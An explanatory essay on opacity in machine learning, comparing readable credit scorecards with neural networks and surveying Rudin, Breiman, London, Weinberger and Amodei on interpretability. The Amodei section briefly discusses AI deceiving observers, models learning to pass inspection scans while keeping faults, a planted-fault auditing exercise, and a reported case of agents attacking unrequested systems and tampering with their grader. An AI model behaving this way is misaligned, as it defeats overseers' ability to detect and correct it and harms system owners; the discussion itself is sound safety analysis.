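# Opacity in Machine Learning: Defect or Source of Useful Patterns, and What It Means for Control

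## What makes a learned model opaque

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. Engineers choose a general mathematical form with adjustable numbers instead of writing the decision rules themselves, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs match past cases. The result is called a learned model. Many learned models predict well even though nobody can follow how they get from the facts of a case to the output. Researchers call this inability to follow the model opacity. People disagree about whether opacity is a fault, and much of the disagreement depends on what is hidden and from whom. Lending is a good example because a readable model and an unreadable one can do the same job.

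### One loan decision, two models

*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) fits a five-line scorecard to the records of 150,000 borrowers. The scorecard estimates the risk that a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years.

| Fact about the borrower | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |
| Share of available revolving credit in use (capped at 1.5) | 10 × the share |
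| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | +1 |
| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Any past payment 30 or more days late | +9 |

A total of 9 points or fewer means an estimated risk of 2.8 per cent, 10 to 14 points means 14.0 per cent, 15 to 17 points means 26.8 per cent, and so on up to 90.0 per cent at 25 points or more. Suppose an applicant is 40, uses 60 per cent of her credit limit, has nine open credit lines and a mortgage, and once paid an instalment a month late. She gets 6 + 1 − 1 + 9 = 15 points, so her estimated risk is 26.8 per cent, and a lender that accepts risks up to 10 per cent would flag her application. She can see that the late payment made the difference, because without it she would have 6 points and a risk of 2.8 per cent.

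A search procedure, rather than a banker, chose these point values from the whole numbers between −10 and 10, and it left out other available facts, such as monthly income. The scorecard is therefore as much a learned model as any neural network. It is readable because Chi and Birbil reduced several of the facts to yes-or-no questions beforehand and restricted the search to whole-number points. According to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026), scorecards based on logistic regression, a statistical method that also uses a weighted sum, remain the default in regulated retail lending.

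*PDx* (2025), a paper on forecasting defaults in digital lending, describes a neural network with three hidden layers of 150 units each and 79,051 adjustable numbers in all, which implies that it takes in 223 facts about each borrower and outputs one number. Each unit in the first layer has its own weight for every fact. It multiplies each fact by its weight, adds up the results, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. The second layer does the same with the 150 outputs of the first, and the third with those of the second. A late payment therefore enters 150 different sums, each with the 222 other facts, and the next two layers combine those sums again. The network has no single weight for late payments, and the effect of one on the estimate depends on everything else about the borrower and can differ from one applicant to the next.

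### How training sets the numbers

The weights start out as random draws. The training procedure feeds in a past borrower, and the network returns a probability of default, which at this stage is worthless. A loss function then puts a figure on the mistake. The one in *PDx* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what really happened. If a borrower defaulted and the network's figure was 0.2, the loss is about 1.61; if the figure was 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Calculus supplies the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The full list of slopes is the gradient, and the procedure moves every weight a small step against its own slope:

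new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

The learning rate is a small number that the engineers choose. The procedure repeats the step many times, with more borrowers, until the loss is low. It only adjusts numbers, so its result is a set of numbers. No one writes a rule about late payments or anything else along the way.

A lender needs a model that is right about new borrowers, since it already knows what past borrowers did. Success on cases outside the training data is called generalisation. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard theory, which compares a model's error rate on the training sample with its probability of error on a fresh case from the same population. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Engineers estimate the probability of error on fresh cases by holding back a test set, a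 batch of cases not used in training.

A model that is too simple underfits. A credit scorecard that used only age, for example, would miss real regularities. A model that is too flexible may overfit, treating noise as regularity. It might memorise that a 43-year-old with seven credit cards and two children defaulted, and then give a low score to every later applicant who looks similar. In this debate, a pattern is a regularity that helps to predict cases not yet seen.

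### Secrecy, skill and scale

Suppose the bank follows the network's output and turns the applicant down. Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives a three-part explanation of why the applicant cannot find out the reason, and later writers still start from it.

The first part is secrecy, since the bank, or the firm that sold it the model, may keep the workings to itself. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity", because the institution could find out the reasons if it wanted to, but the customer could not. The second part is a lack of technical training. An applicant who was given the code and all 79,051 numbers would not understand the model any better unless she knew how to read them.

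Burrell's third kind of opacity remains even when a skilled engineer has full access to the system. She attributes it to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the scale at which people reason. The network treats each borrower as a point in a space of 223 dimensions, while people weigh a handful of considerations at a time and like each of them to have a name. The quantities a network learns to compute in its middle layers may have no name, or any clear meaning for specialists in the field. This is part of what the philosopher Paul Humphreys meant by "representational opacity", a term that *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up.

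The three sources of opacity call for different remedies. Disclosure removes secrecy, and an expert can make up for missing training, but neither reduces the mismatch. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) similarly distinguishes between opacity that comes from the nature of a model and opacity that comes from restricted access or a particular user's standpoint. Most of the philosophical argument concerns the first kind. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers only the opacity that remains for people who already have the skill and the access.

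### Opacity for whom

Burrell sorts opacity by its cause. Humphreys (2009) had earlier defined it by who lacks which knowledge, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, as part of a larger argument that computers push people from the centre of science. Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Which elements are relevant depends on the process and the person; a step in a proof may be crucial to one mathematician and trivial to another. A process is *essentially* opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

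The second definition, unlike the first, does not mention time. San Pedro concludes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity can decrease as someone learns more, perhaps to nothing, while essential opacity cannot fall below a certain level. A course in statistics may make the loan network less opaque to the applicant, but if the network is essentially opaque to human beings, no course will make it fully transparent.

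*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) interprets "impossible" here as practically rather than logically impossible, because time, money and computing power are limited. Humphreys allows that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now handle only by simulation, the opacity would disappear, because people with the same minds would have a different process to follow.

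The number of steps in a computation can explain only part of a learned model's opacity. Humphreys stresses computations too fast and too complex for any group of people to reproduce, but a clerk could reproduce one of the loan network's predictions by hand. It takes about 78,600 multiplications, so at ten seconds each, the clerk could check every step in 27 working days and still have no idea what in the applicant's record had counted against her. (For larger networks, even the arithmetic is out of reach.) Creel makes the related point that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow live, yet people can understand it afterwards. The clerk lacks what Creel calls functional transparency, which is knowledge of the high-level rule by which the program turns inputs into outputs. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) grants that deep networks are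 "fully transparent" in a plain mathematical sense, but holds that nobody can know which algorithm such a network carries out, because the algorithm took shape during training. If Humphreys's definition is to fit the loan network, then, the relevant elements should include that algorithm as well as the arithmetic.

### Why this output, and how training got there

Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. A person may not understand either, and Stein and Raidl (2026) distinguish the two cases in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Prediction opacity is not knowing which real-world patterns a trained model has encoded, and so not knowing why it gives the output it does. Learning opacity is not understanding how the weights changed during training, or why training behaves as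 it does. The scorecard shows that learning opacity can occur without prediction opacity, since a person can read the card without retracing the search through the whole numbers.

Whether learning opacity exists is disputed. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) treats the training procedure as transparent and only the finished network as opaque. Students in a first course often have to program the procedure themselves. Stein and Raidl can accept nearly all of this, and they agree that researchers with full access have a complete and exact description of the process. But they object that this description does not allow anyone to foresee, even roughly, what training will do, and they trace this to three properties that scientists know from complex systems in nature.

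One source of opacity is sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In a standard equation for population growth, starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead to 0.530 and 0.996 after ten generations. For networks, Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which the method for drawing the initial random weights determined whether training converged at all, or changed the error on test data by as much as 12 per cent. This is a looser sense of sensitivity, because the experiments compared different methods rather than two nearly identical starts. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that much depends on what counts as a small change.

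Feedback is another property that makes a learned model opaque. Each weight's next step depends on the gradient, which depends on all the weights and so changes with every step. Researchers struggle to find a usable theory of how the weights of a realistic network will change, so they generalise from experiments, and some of the results have failed to replicate. The last property is sensitivity to context, which for a network means the training data and their order. In one image-recognition experiment, an imperceptible change to a single training picture reversed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test pictures.

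The best-known open question about learned models is why they generalise. Classical theory guarantees that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data only if the training procedure chooses from a class of models with limited flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment by Zhang and others, who replaced the labels on a standard set of training images with random ones. Ordinary networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly. Networks this flexible fall outside the classical guarantee, yet the same networks did well on new images when trained with the true labels. A common explanation is that training favours the simplest of the many models that fit the data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new cases, so the explanation lacks the kind of proof that supported the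 classical guarantee.

One supposed puzzle of deep learning is double descent, in which error on new cases falls, rises and then falls again as models grow. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) points out that the effect also appears in older, simpler methods, and argues that existing mathematical bounds can account for it. But a later survey, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (November 2026), still describes a complete theory of the effect as "elusive".

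Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible, because removing the three properties would change how networks learn. This is plausible for learning opacity, the inability to forecast where training will lead. Extending the conclusion to prediction opacity, the inability to interpret the trained model, would require further argument. Stein and Raidl also allow that a coarse description of training might be possible, much as ecologists describe how predator and prey populations rise and fall without following each animal.

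### Two meanings of "black box"

The everyday term for this opacity, "black box", combines two claims. Henry (2026) separates them in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, a blog post by a self-described armchair researcher. A speaker at a university event had told the audience that AIs are black boxes and that no one fully understands how they work. Henry replies that "we cannot look inside" is a different statement from "we have not finished understanding what we see". The first is true for a customer who sends text to a company's model and gets text back. It is false for anyone who holds the weights, because they can read the model's internal state layer by layer, and researchers are developing methods to interpret it. The second is true for everyone. Henry compares the situation to that of biologists studying the worm *C. elegans*, who have had the complete wiring diagram of its 302 neurons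 since the 1980s and still argue about what it does.

A model can be a black box to an applicant in only one of these senses. A scorecard in a locked drawer is an example of the first, and a network whose weights the bank has published is an example of the second. Neither sense settles what the applicant is owed. Müller observes that people who ask "why?" about a refusal of this kind want a justification, not just a causal account. The dispute is over what a justification requires.

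Some people consider opacity a defect and argue that, when a decision matters, engineers should remove it or use a model that people can read. Others argue that opacity comes with the ability to find patterns too subtle and numerous for any rule a person could follow, so requiring readable models means giving up good predictions. A third group holds that accountability never depended on understanding how a model works internally, because the people and institutions that use the model must answer for a refusal, justify it and correct mistakes.

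## The case for engineering opacity away

A bank that relies on the neural network still has to give the rejected applicant reasons. A common approach is to fit a second, simpler model to the network's outputs and read the reasons off that model. The second model could be a scorecard like Chi and Birbil's, except that its points would predict the network's decision instead of the borrower's default. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin urges people to stop relying on such explanations for decisions that can seriously harm someone, and to use models they can read instead.

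### Rudin's dilemma

"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation sometimes fails to match, nobody can trust it, and Rudin concludes that nobody can trust the model either. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the person who receives one cannot tell whether it is right. *Interprétable plutôt qu'explicable* (Guillaud, 2026) quotes the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, who restates the argument and adds that nobody has solved the problem since.

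Suppose the bank's explanatory scorecard matches the network on 900 of 1,000 applicants. The 100 mismatches are the easy part of the problem, because the bank can run every applicant through both models, list the cases where they disagree and withhold the scorecard's reasons in those cases.

Two models can make the same decision in different ways. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. A tool that used only age and criminal history could produce the same scores, and the explanation "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" would then match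 its output but be wrong about how it works. Comparing outputs cannot expose this mistake. This objection is stronger than the dilemma because it applies even to an explanation that matches the model every time.

The dilemma also assumes that an explanation is a complete second model, but some explanations are much smaller. "If you had owed $1,000 less, you would have qualified" is a claim about one applicant, and the bank can check it by changing that figure and running the network again. The claim can be exactly true of the network, even though nobody could use it to replace the network. Rudin has other objections to such statements, including that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and that the statement does not help an official who knows something relevant that is not in the database. These are reasons to think that the statements tell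 people too little, not that they must be wrong.

Finally, distrusting the explanation doesn't by itself justify distrusting the model. The bank trusted its network because of its results on the test set, and a poor explanation doesn't change those results. Rudin also needs the premise that good test results are not enough when the stakes are high.

Rudin accepts some uses for partial explanations. She writes that many methods called explanations compute useful "summary statistics of predictions", and she would like people to call them that. She also describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. In her view, "even an explainable model" would have revealed the problem. An approximate account can therefore help engineers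 find faults, provided they know where it agrees with the model and do not mistake it for how the model reached its answer. The dilemma and the point about COMPAS are arguments against giving the same account to a borrower or a defendant as *the* reason for a decision.

### Why Rudin expects little loss of accuracy

Rudin calls the common belief that readable models predict less accurately a myth. If they were much less accurate, the case for them would be weaker, because a hospital might reasonably value a correct diagnosis more than an explanation. On data from Broward County, Florida, a learned model of three rules has a similar error rate to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Using fewer factors also leaves less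 room for clerical mistakes. If clerks get each of 130 entries wrong 1 per cent of the time, about 73 per cent of the forms will contain at least one error.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against neural networks than it looks. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. By Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand, and it would probably be readable if published. Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods were about equally accurate at predicting re-arrest, and these are more directly relevant.

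In an August 2026 interview, Rudin gave a more general argument (Scallan, 2026, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*). Data about loans, crime and health are noisy. Of a hundred borrowers with nearly identical records, some will default because of a divorce or a lost job that the data don't record. A complicated model can draw finer distinctions among these borrowers, but with a limited sample it may be overfitting. Rudin argued that simple models therefore do as well as complicated ones. She said that she and her collaborators have several mathematical results showing this, which hold "under very general conditions" when the data are noisy. She added that when many models fit equally well, some of them are often simple.

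She also told Scallan that she came to this view through a project for Con Edison, the New York power company, which wanted to predict failures in its grid from barely intelligible repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Her first attempt, with a black-box method, was "a disaster" and recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the company's engineers could read them and point out errors in both the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the black boxes.

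The story supports using readable models to clean up data, but it is less clear whether the final model also had to be readable. In the earlier paper, Rudin reports that the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed version of the grid data, so most of the improvement came from repairs to the data, which a black box could have used as well. Still, the most accurate predictors her team found were simple ones. The argument from noise also applies only to tables of facts that already have names, such as age or number of late payments. For images, Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains, though she thinks engineers can build some interpretability into those systems without losing accuracy.

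### The asthma rule

The premise that Rudin's dilemma lacked, that good test results are not enough, has a famous case behind it. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tell the story. In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks did best. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5.)

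Another team on the project was training a system that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that a history of asthma *lowers* a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers took the rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest.

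A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had made them look safe. Testing on held-out patients could not have revealed this, because those patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same treatment, so the asthma rule improved predictions on the test set. Once a hospital acts on the model, the test set no longer represents its patients.

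The researchers inferred, without observing it directly, that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern, because the cruder system had. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they could not list the other patterns of this kind that it might contain. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also get more aggressive treatment. The researchers dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see its single weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive or to zero.

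Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each, and used a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

risk score = baseline + one term for each fact + one term for each of a few pairs of facts

A doctor can view each single-fact term as a curve, such as risk plotted against age, and each pair as a coloured map. The risk score is the logarithm of the odds of death, so a simple formula turns it into a probability. The model had 56 terms and reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, an opaque method that combines many decision trees. It found the asthma pattern again. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain, which the 1990s project had not noticed. The researchers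 suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care, and recommend further investigation before anyone uses those terms.

This case is strong evidence that an accurate model can contain a lethal pattern that no ordinary test will find, but weaker evidence that readability is a sufficient safeguard. The rule displayed the pattern, but doctors had to know how hospitals treat asthmatics to see why it was dangerous. They questioned the rule because it contradicted what they believed about asthma, and a misleading rule that fitted their beliefs might have passed. The mistake was using the model to decide who gets care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired version is a good model for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen under existing care.

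Larger models are also harder to read, even when they have this form. The 2015 paper's second study, on patients who return to hospital within 30 days, used a model with more than 4,000 terms. The paper does not try to go through them all, and instead explains the model's predictions for three patients by showing the six largest terms for each.

### Amodei's safety argument

The pneumonia researchers were lucky to have a readable system that could find the same pattern as the networks. Nobody has a rule list that can do the work of a large language model. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's developer, Anthropic, makes the case against opacity in such systems in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025).

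Nobody writes the rules a trained system follows, so it may acquire tendencies that nobody intended. Amodei worries mainly that it might learn to deceive people or seek power. Watching its behaviour is a poor test, because a deceptive system would behave well while observed. He compares relying on this test to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. The argument is therefore that developers need evidence from inside the system to rule out such tendencies. Amodei expected enormously capable AI systems as early as 2026 or 2027, so he considered it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work".

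In the essay, Amodei said he was "very concerned" about deploying powerful systems without better interpretability. This comes close to demanding a ban on deploying them until their makers can see why they act, and people sometimes read it that way, but he did not go that far. He called interpretability "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes faults easier to find, and he opposed a legal duty to inspect models from the inside, arguing that nobody yet knew what such a law should require. He expected reliable diagnosis of even very advanced models within five to ten years, which could be well after those models arrived, though Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027.

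The premise about behaviour is open to challenge. Anthropic ran an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others tried to find it. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded and that some of them made good use of interpretability tools, which suggests that the tools help but not that they are necessary. The researcher Sayash Kapoor goes further. He told VentureBeat, for *The interpretable AI playbook*, that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour and works best alongside filters and other checks.

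Later events suggest that the premise was too strong in one respect, because dangerous behaviour can sometimes be seen without interpretability. In 2025 Amodei thought that interpretability was the likeliest source of "smoking gun" evidence that AI was dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for slower progress and gave two reasons. One was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had openly attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program that graded their work. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The narrower claim still holds, because good behaviour in a test does not show that a system would behave well elsewhere.

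Amodei gives inspection a smaller role in his latest statement, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November (Amodei, 2026). He writes that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, on "how well we can look inside it", and on whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back when something looks wrong. In this account, the inability to see inside a model is one weakness among several, and outside evaluators and limits on the pace of development are meant to make up for part of it.

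### Building readable models and reading trained ones

Rudin and Amodei both want less opacity, but they are asking engineers to do different things. Rudin wants them to restrict the form of the model *before* training. One version of the idea, which Rudin sets out for rule lists and decision trees, has the training procedure search for the model with the smallest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

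where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the procedure adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best model under such a restriction can take far more computation than training a network, and somebody has to decide which facts and forms the users will understand.

Engineering opacity away has a clear test of success. A person must be able to follow how the model reaches each output, and the model must predict about as well as the best opaque one. Rudin bases a legal proposal on this test: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require companies to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. Kayser-Bril, quoted by Guillaud, also thinks legislators could require interpretable models where performance is equal, but sees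 the obstacle as commercial, since nobody will pay for a short list of conditions they could apply in their heads. The proposal would not apply where no interpretable alternative exists, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability leave the network as it is and try to work out afterwards what its internal parts compute. Amodei's standard of success is a "brain scan" with a high probability of detecting a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive. Goodfire, a company that develops tools for this work, goes further in *On Optimism for Interpretability*, where it says engineers should be able to trace a fault to particular parts of the model and particular training data, remove it without damaging anything else, and eventually design a network's internal workings on purpose. Goodfire concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour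 such methods can ultimately explain.

Success is also harder to verify than for a scorecard. If a scan finds nothing, the model may be sound or the scan may have missed a fault. Planting known faults, as Anthropic did, gives some idea of how often a scan misses faults, at least ones that resemble those planted. Amodei adds that developers should be very reluctant to train a model on its scan results, because the model might learn to pass the scan while keeping the fault.

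Rudin's dilemma does not apply directly to this research, which studies the network's own parts instead of fitting a second model to its outputs. Her worry about false accounts still applies, because any description short of the full list of weights leaves something out. But researchers can test a description of a part by altering that part, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a part they had associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

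The two kinds of success would also benefit different people. A borrower can add up her own points on a scorecard, but the results of a scan go to the developer. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, objects that the knowledge Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down would stay "inside the building", where it would not help users decide whether to trust an output.

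## The case for valuing patterns that people cannot follow

Rudin and Amodei both treat opacity as a weakness. Other writers reason that if an unreadable model gives better predictions than any readable one, it has picked up regularities that the readable models miss. Some of them draw only a practical conclusion about when to use an opaque model. David Weinberger, a former philosophy professor who writes about technology, goes further and argues that the models are hard to follow because the world itself is hard to follow.

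### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman made the practical case a decade before deep learning took off. He pictured nature as a black box that takes in facts, such as this week's weather over Los Angeles, and produces an outcome, such as tomorrow's ozone level. A statistician may want to predict the outcome or to learn how nature connects it with the facts. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures by how they pursue these goals.

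Members of the data-modelling culture, 98 per cent of statisticians by his estimate, first assume what kind of mechanism is in the box, for example that the outcome is a weighted sum of the facts plus random noise. They then estimate the weights from data and read them as information about nature. Members of the algorithmic culture assume very little about the mechanism. They look for any function that predicts well, however complicated, and judge it by its errors on a test set.

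Breiman thought that statisticians in the first culture often fooled themselves. Their conclusions are about "the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism", so if the model is a poor imitation of nature, the conclusions may be false. The usual checks give little protection. When he simulated data with seven variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved.

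He also thought that the second culture predicted better. A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction, and almost anyone can read one. (Breiman once showed a tree about court delays to a group of Colorado judges, who had no trouble seeing which district was slow.) A random forest, his preferred method, grows a hundred or so trees on the same data, builds some chance into each, and takes a vote. He compared the two on ten data sets, including these:

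| Data set | One tree, % of test cases wrong | Forest, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Satellite | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |

A random forest may predict by a vote among a hundred decision trees, which nobody can follow. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He concluded that accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods".

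The gains in the table are uneven, and a single tree is only one kind of readable model. Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac, described another in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. He had built a "Fat Scorecard" with 27 characteristics and 162 point values, and it slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same lending data. Hoadley did not claim that this would happen on every data set, but his result means that comparing an opaque model with one simple method is not enough to show whether a pattern needs an opaque model.

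Breiman also argued that people can learn more about nature from an opaque model than from a readable one. His example used 19 facts about each of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting that every patient would survive would be wrong 20.6 per cent of the time. Logistic regression was wrong 17.4 per cent of the time and a random forest 12.3 per cent. Judging by the regression's weights, facts 7 and 11 were the important ones, yet a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9 per cent of the time, worse than predicting survival for everyone. Breiman then scrambled each fact in turn among the held-out patients and measured how much the forest's errors rose. They rose most for facts 12 and 17, which were closely correlated. A forest that used either one alone was wrong only 14.3 per cent of the time.

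"The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information," Breiman wrote. Rudin could accept most of this, since the scrambling test summarises the model's behaviour and is not meant to give the reason for an individual patient's prediction. But the example does undercut the idea that people learn about the world only from models they can read. The readable model's weights were misleading, and its poor predictions were the sign that something was wrong.

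Two statisticians objected that prediction is seldom the only goal. Bradley Efron accepted that any method that reads addresses correctly will satisfy the post office, but pointed out that most surveys aim to identify causes. David Cox observed that people often need predictions for conditions unlike those in the data, such as how cancer rates would change if medical X-rays were cut by a tenth. Breiman replied "I agree" to Cox's point, which was a large concession. The hospital in the pneumonia case wanted this kind of prediction because it planned to change who received care.

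### When good results are enough

In 2019, the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm described cases in which she thought people should accept an answer without an explanation. One is when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one. Researchers in her field spend hours outlining objects in microscope pictures, and a network that does the job with a few wrong pixels saves them a great deal of labour. Another is when the opaque system gives the best results available, even if its mistakes do serious harm, as when software helps radiologists find cancers. Holm also values opaque models because they can prompt research. For example, a network could tell men's retinas from women's, a difference no one had noticed, and researchers went looking for the reason.

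She acknowledges that her defence has limits. It assumes that the user can work out how serious mistakes would be and what "best" means, and a hidden bias can make both calculations wrong. She also does not think a black box can explain why a bridge collapsed.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that structural engineers know the relevant causes well enough to explain each decision, while doctors mostly do not. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although how it works remains uncertain. Trials had shown that such treatments helped, or long experience had suggested it.

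Explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer developed more cancer if they took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to protect them. London infers that when causal knowledge is this incomplete, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because doctors can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed.

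A drug trial shows what a drug does because researchers give it to some patients and not to others. A test set cannot show what would happen if people acted on a model's predictions, which is why it did not reveal the danger in the asthma rule. London wants trials that compare the model with standard care and measure what happens to patients. He also wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks for which it has passed, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. The comparison with drugs holds if models meet these requirements, but a good test score would rarely be enough to meet them.

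London thus agrees with Rudin that a test score is not enough, but proposes a different remedy. He adds that readability can mislead people, because someone who sees that a model links asthma with survival may mistake the link for a cause and act on it.

### Weinberger's claim that the world is the black box

Holm and London defend the use of models that nobody can explain, while Weinberger wants people to stop regarding the lack of an explanation as a failure. His argument, first made in a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, starts with a task that traditional programs do badly, reading handwritten digits. A programmer might tell the computer that a 1 is an upright line and an 8 is a small circle on top of a larger one, but real handwriting departs from these descriptions, so the program misreads many digits. A learning system works from thousands of labelled pictures instead. Breiman reports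 that one method that averaged over 1,000 trees misread 0.7 per cent of 50,000 test digits, close to the limits of human error.

Weinberger argues that such models succeed where rules fail because they relate far more details, and finer ones, than any rule could, and because nobody requires the result to make sense to people. He imagines a model that uses a relationship no doctor could remember or state as a rule. In it, a pattern of veins in the retina signals the onset of arthritis, but only if 50 other facts in the health record have particular values, and the 50 facts can themselves vary.

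He concludes from this that the world is "the real black box". He argues that people who complain that "we don't know how it works" are admitting that it works. If it works, it has "uncovered something truthful about the world" that is too complex to explain, so the inexplicability is "not a drawback but a truth". In his view, physical laws don't change this. They predict how long a coin takes to fall from a tower accurately enough for any ordinary purpose, but a perfect answer would have to include the draught from nearby pigeons and the pull of distant stars.

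In *A Plea for Inexplicability*, Weinberger (2023) states the claim more cautiously. Some models may be inexplicable merely because no one has found the explanation yet, and a model's complexity only "sometimes" reflects the world's. He hopes that accepting this will weaken the West's attachment to mastery and lead people to value particular cases as much as general rules. He also supports interpretability research, and compares himself to someone who wants to preserve the wilds but does not oppose eco-friendly housing. He calls interpretability a "powerful weapon" against bias, though he doubts that it will always be enough as models grow. He worries that the public will hear only that inexplicability is a fault to overcome.

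He has never presented the argument as settled. In *Dust Rising* (2021), the blog post announcing the first essay, he wrote that about a dozen people had read drafts and none of them entirely agreed.

### Three contrasts between rules and learned patterns

Weinberger acknowledges that learned models generalise, but he argues that their generalisations lack three things people valued in the traditional kind.

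The first contrast is that people can understand traditional generalisations but not machine-learned ones. This is true of neural networks, but it comes from the form of the model, not from learning itself. A search procedure chose the points on Chi and Birbil's scorecard, yet anyone can read them. Some traditional models are also harder to understand than they look. *Reflections on Breiman's Two Cultures of Statistical Modeling* makes this point about logistic regression with several variables.

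Weinberger describes the second contrast differently in his two essays. In Aeon he says that traditional generalisations often support deduction (if all mammals breathe air and whales are mammals, then whales breathe air), whereas a learned model gives only probabilities. But many familiar generalisations, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, also give only probabilities. He draws a better contrast in the later essay, where he says that traditional generalisations explain many different kinds of case, while a learned one may not hold outside the model that contains it. The law of gravity covers both coins and planets, but a pattern in the loan network may apply only to that lender's loans, even if it covers millions of borrowers.

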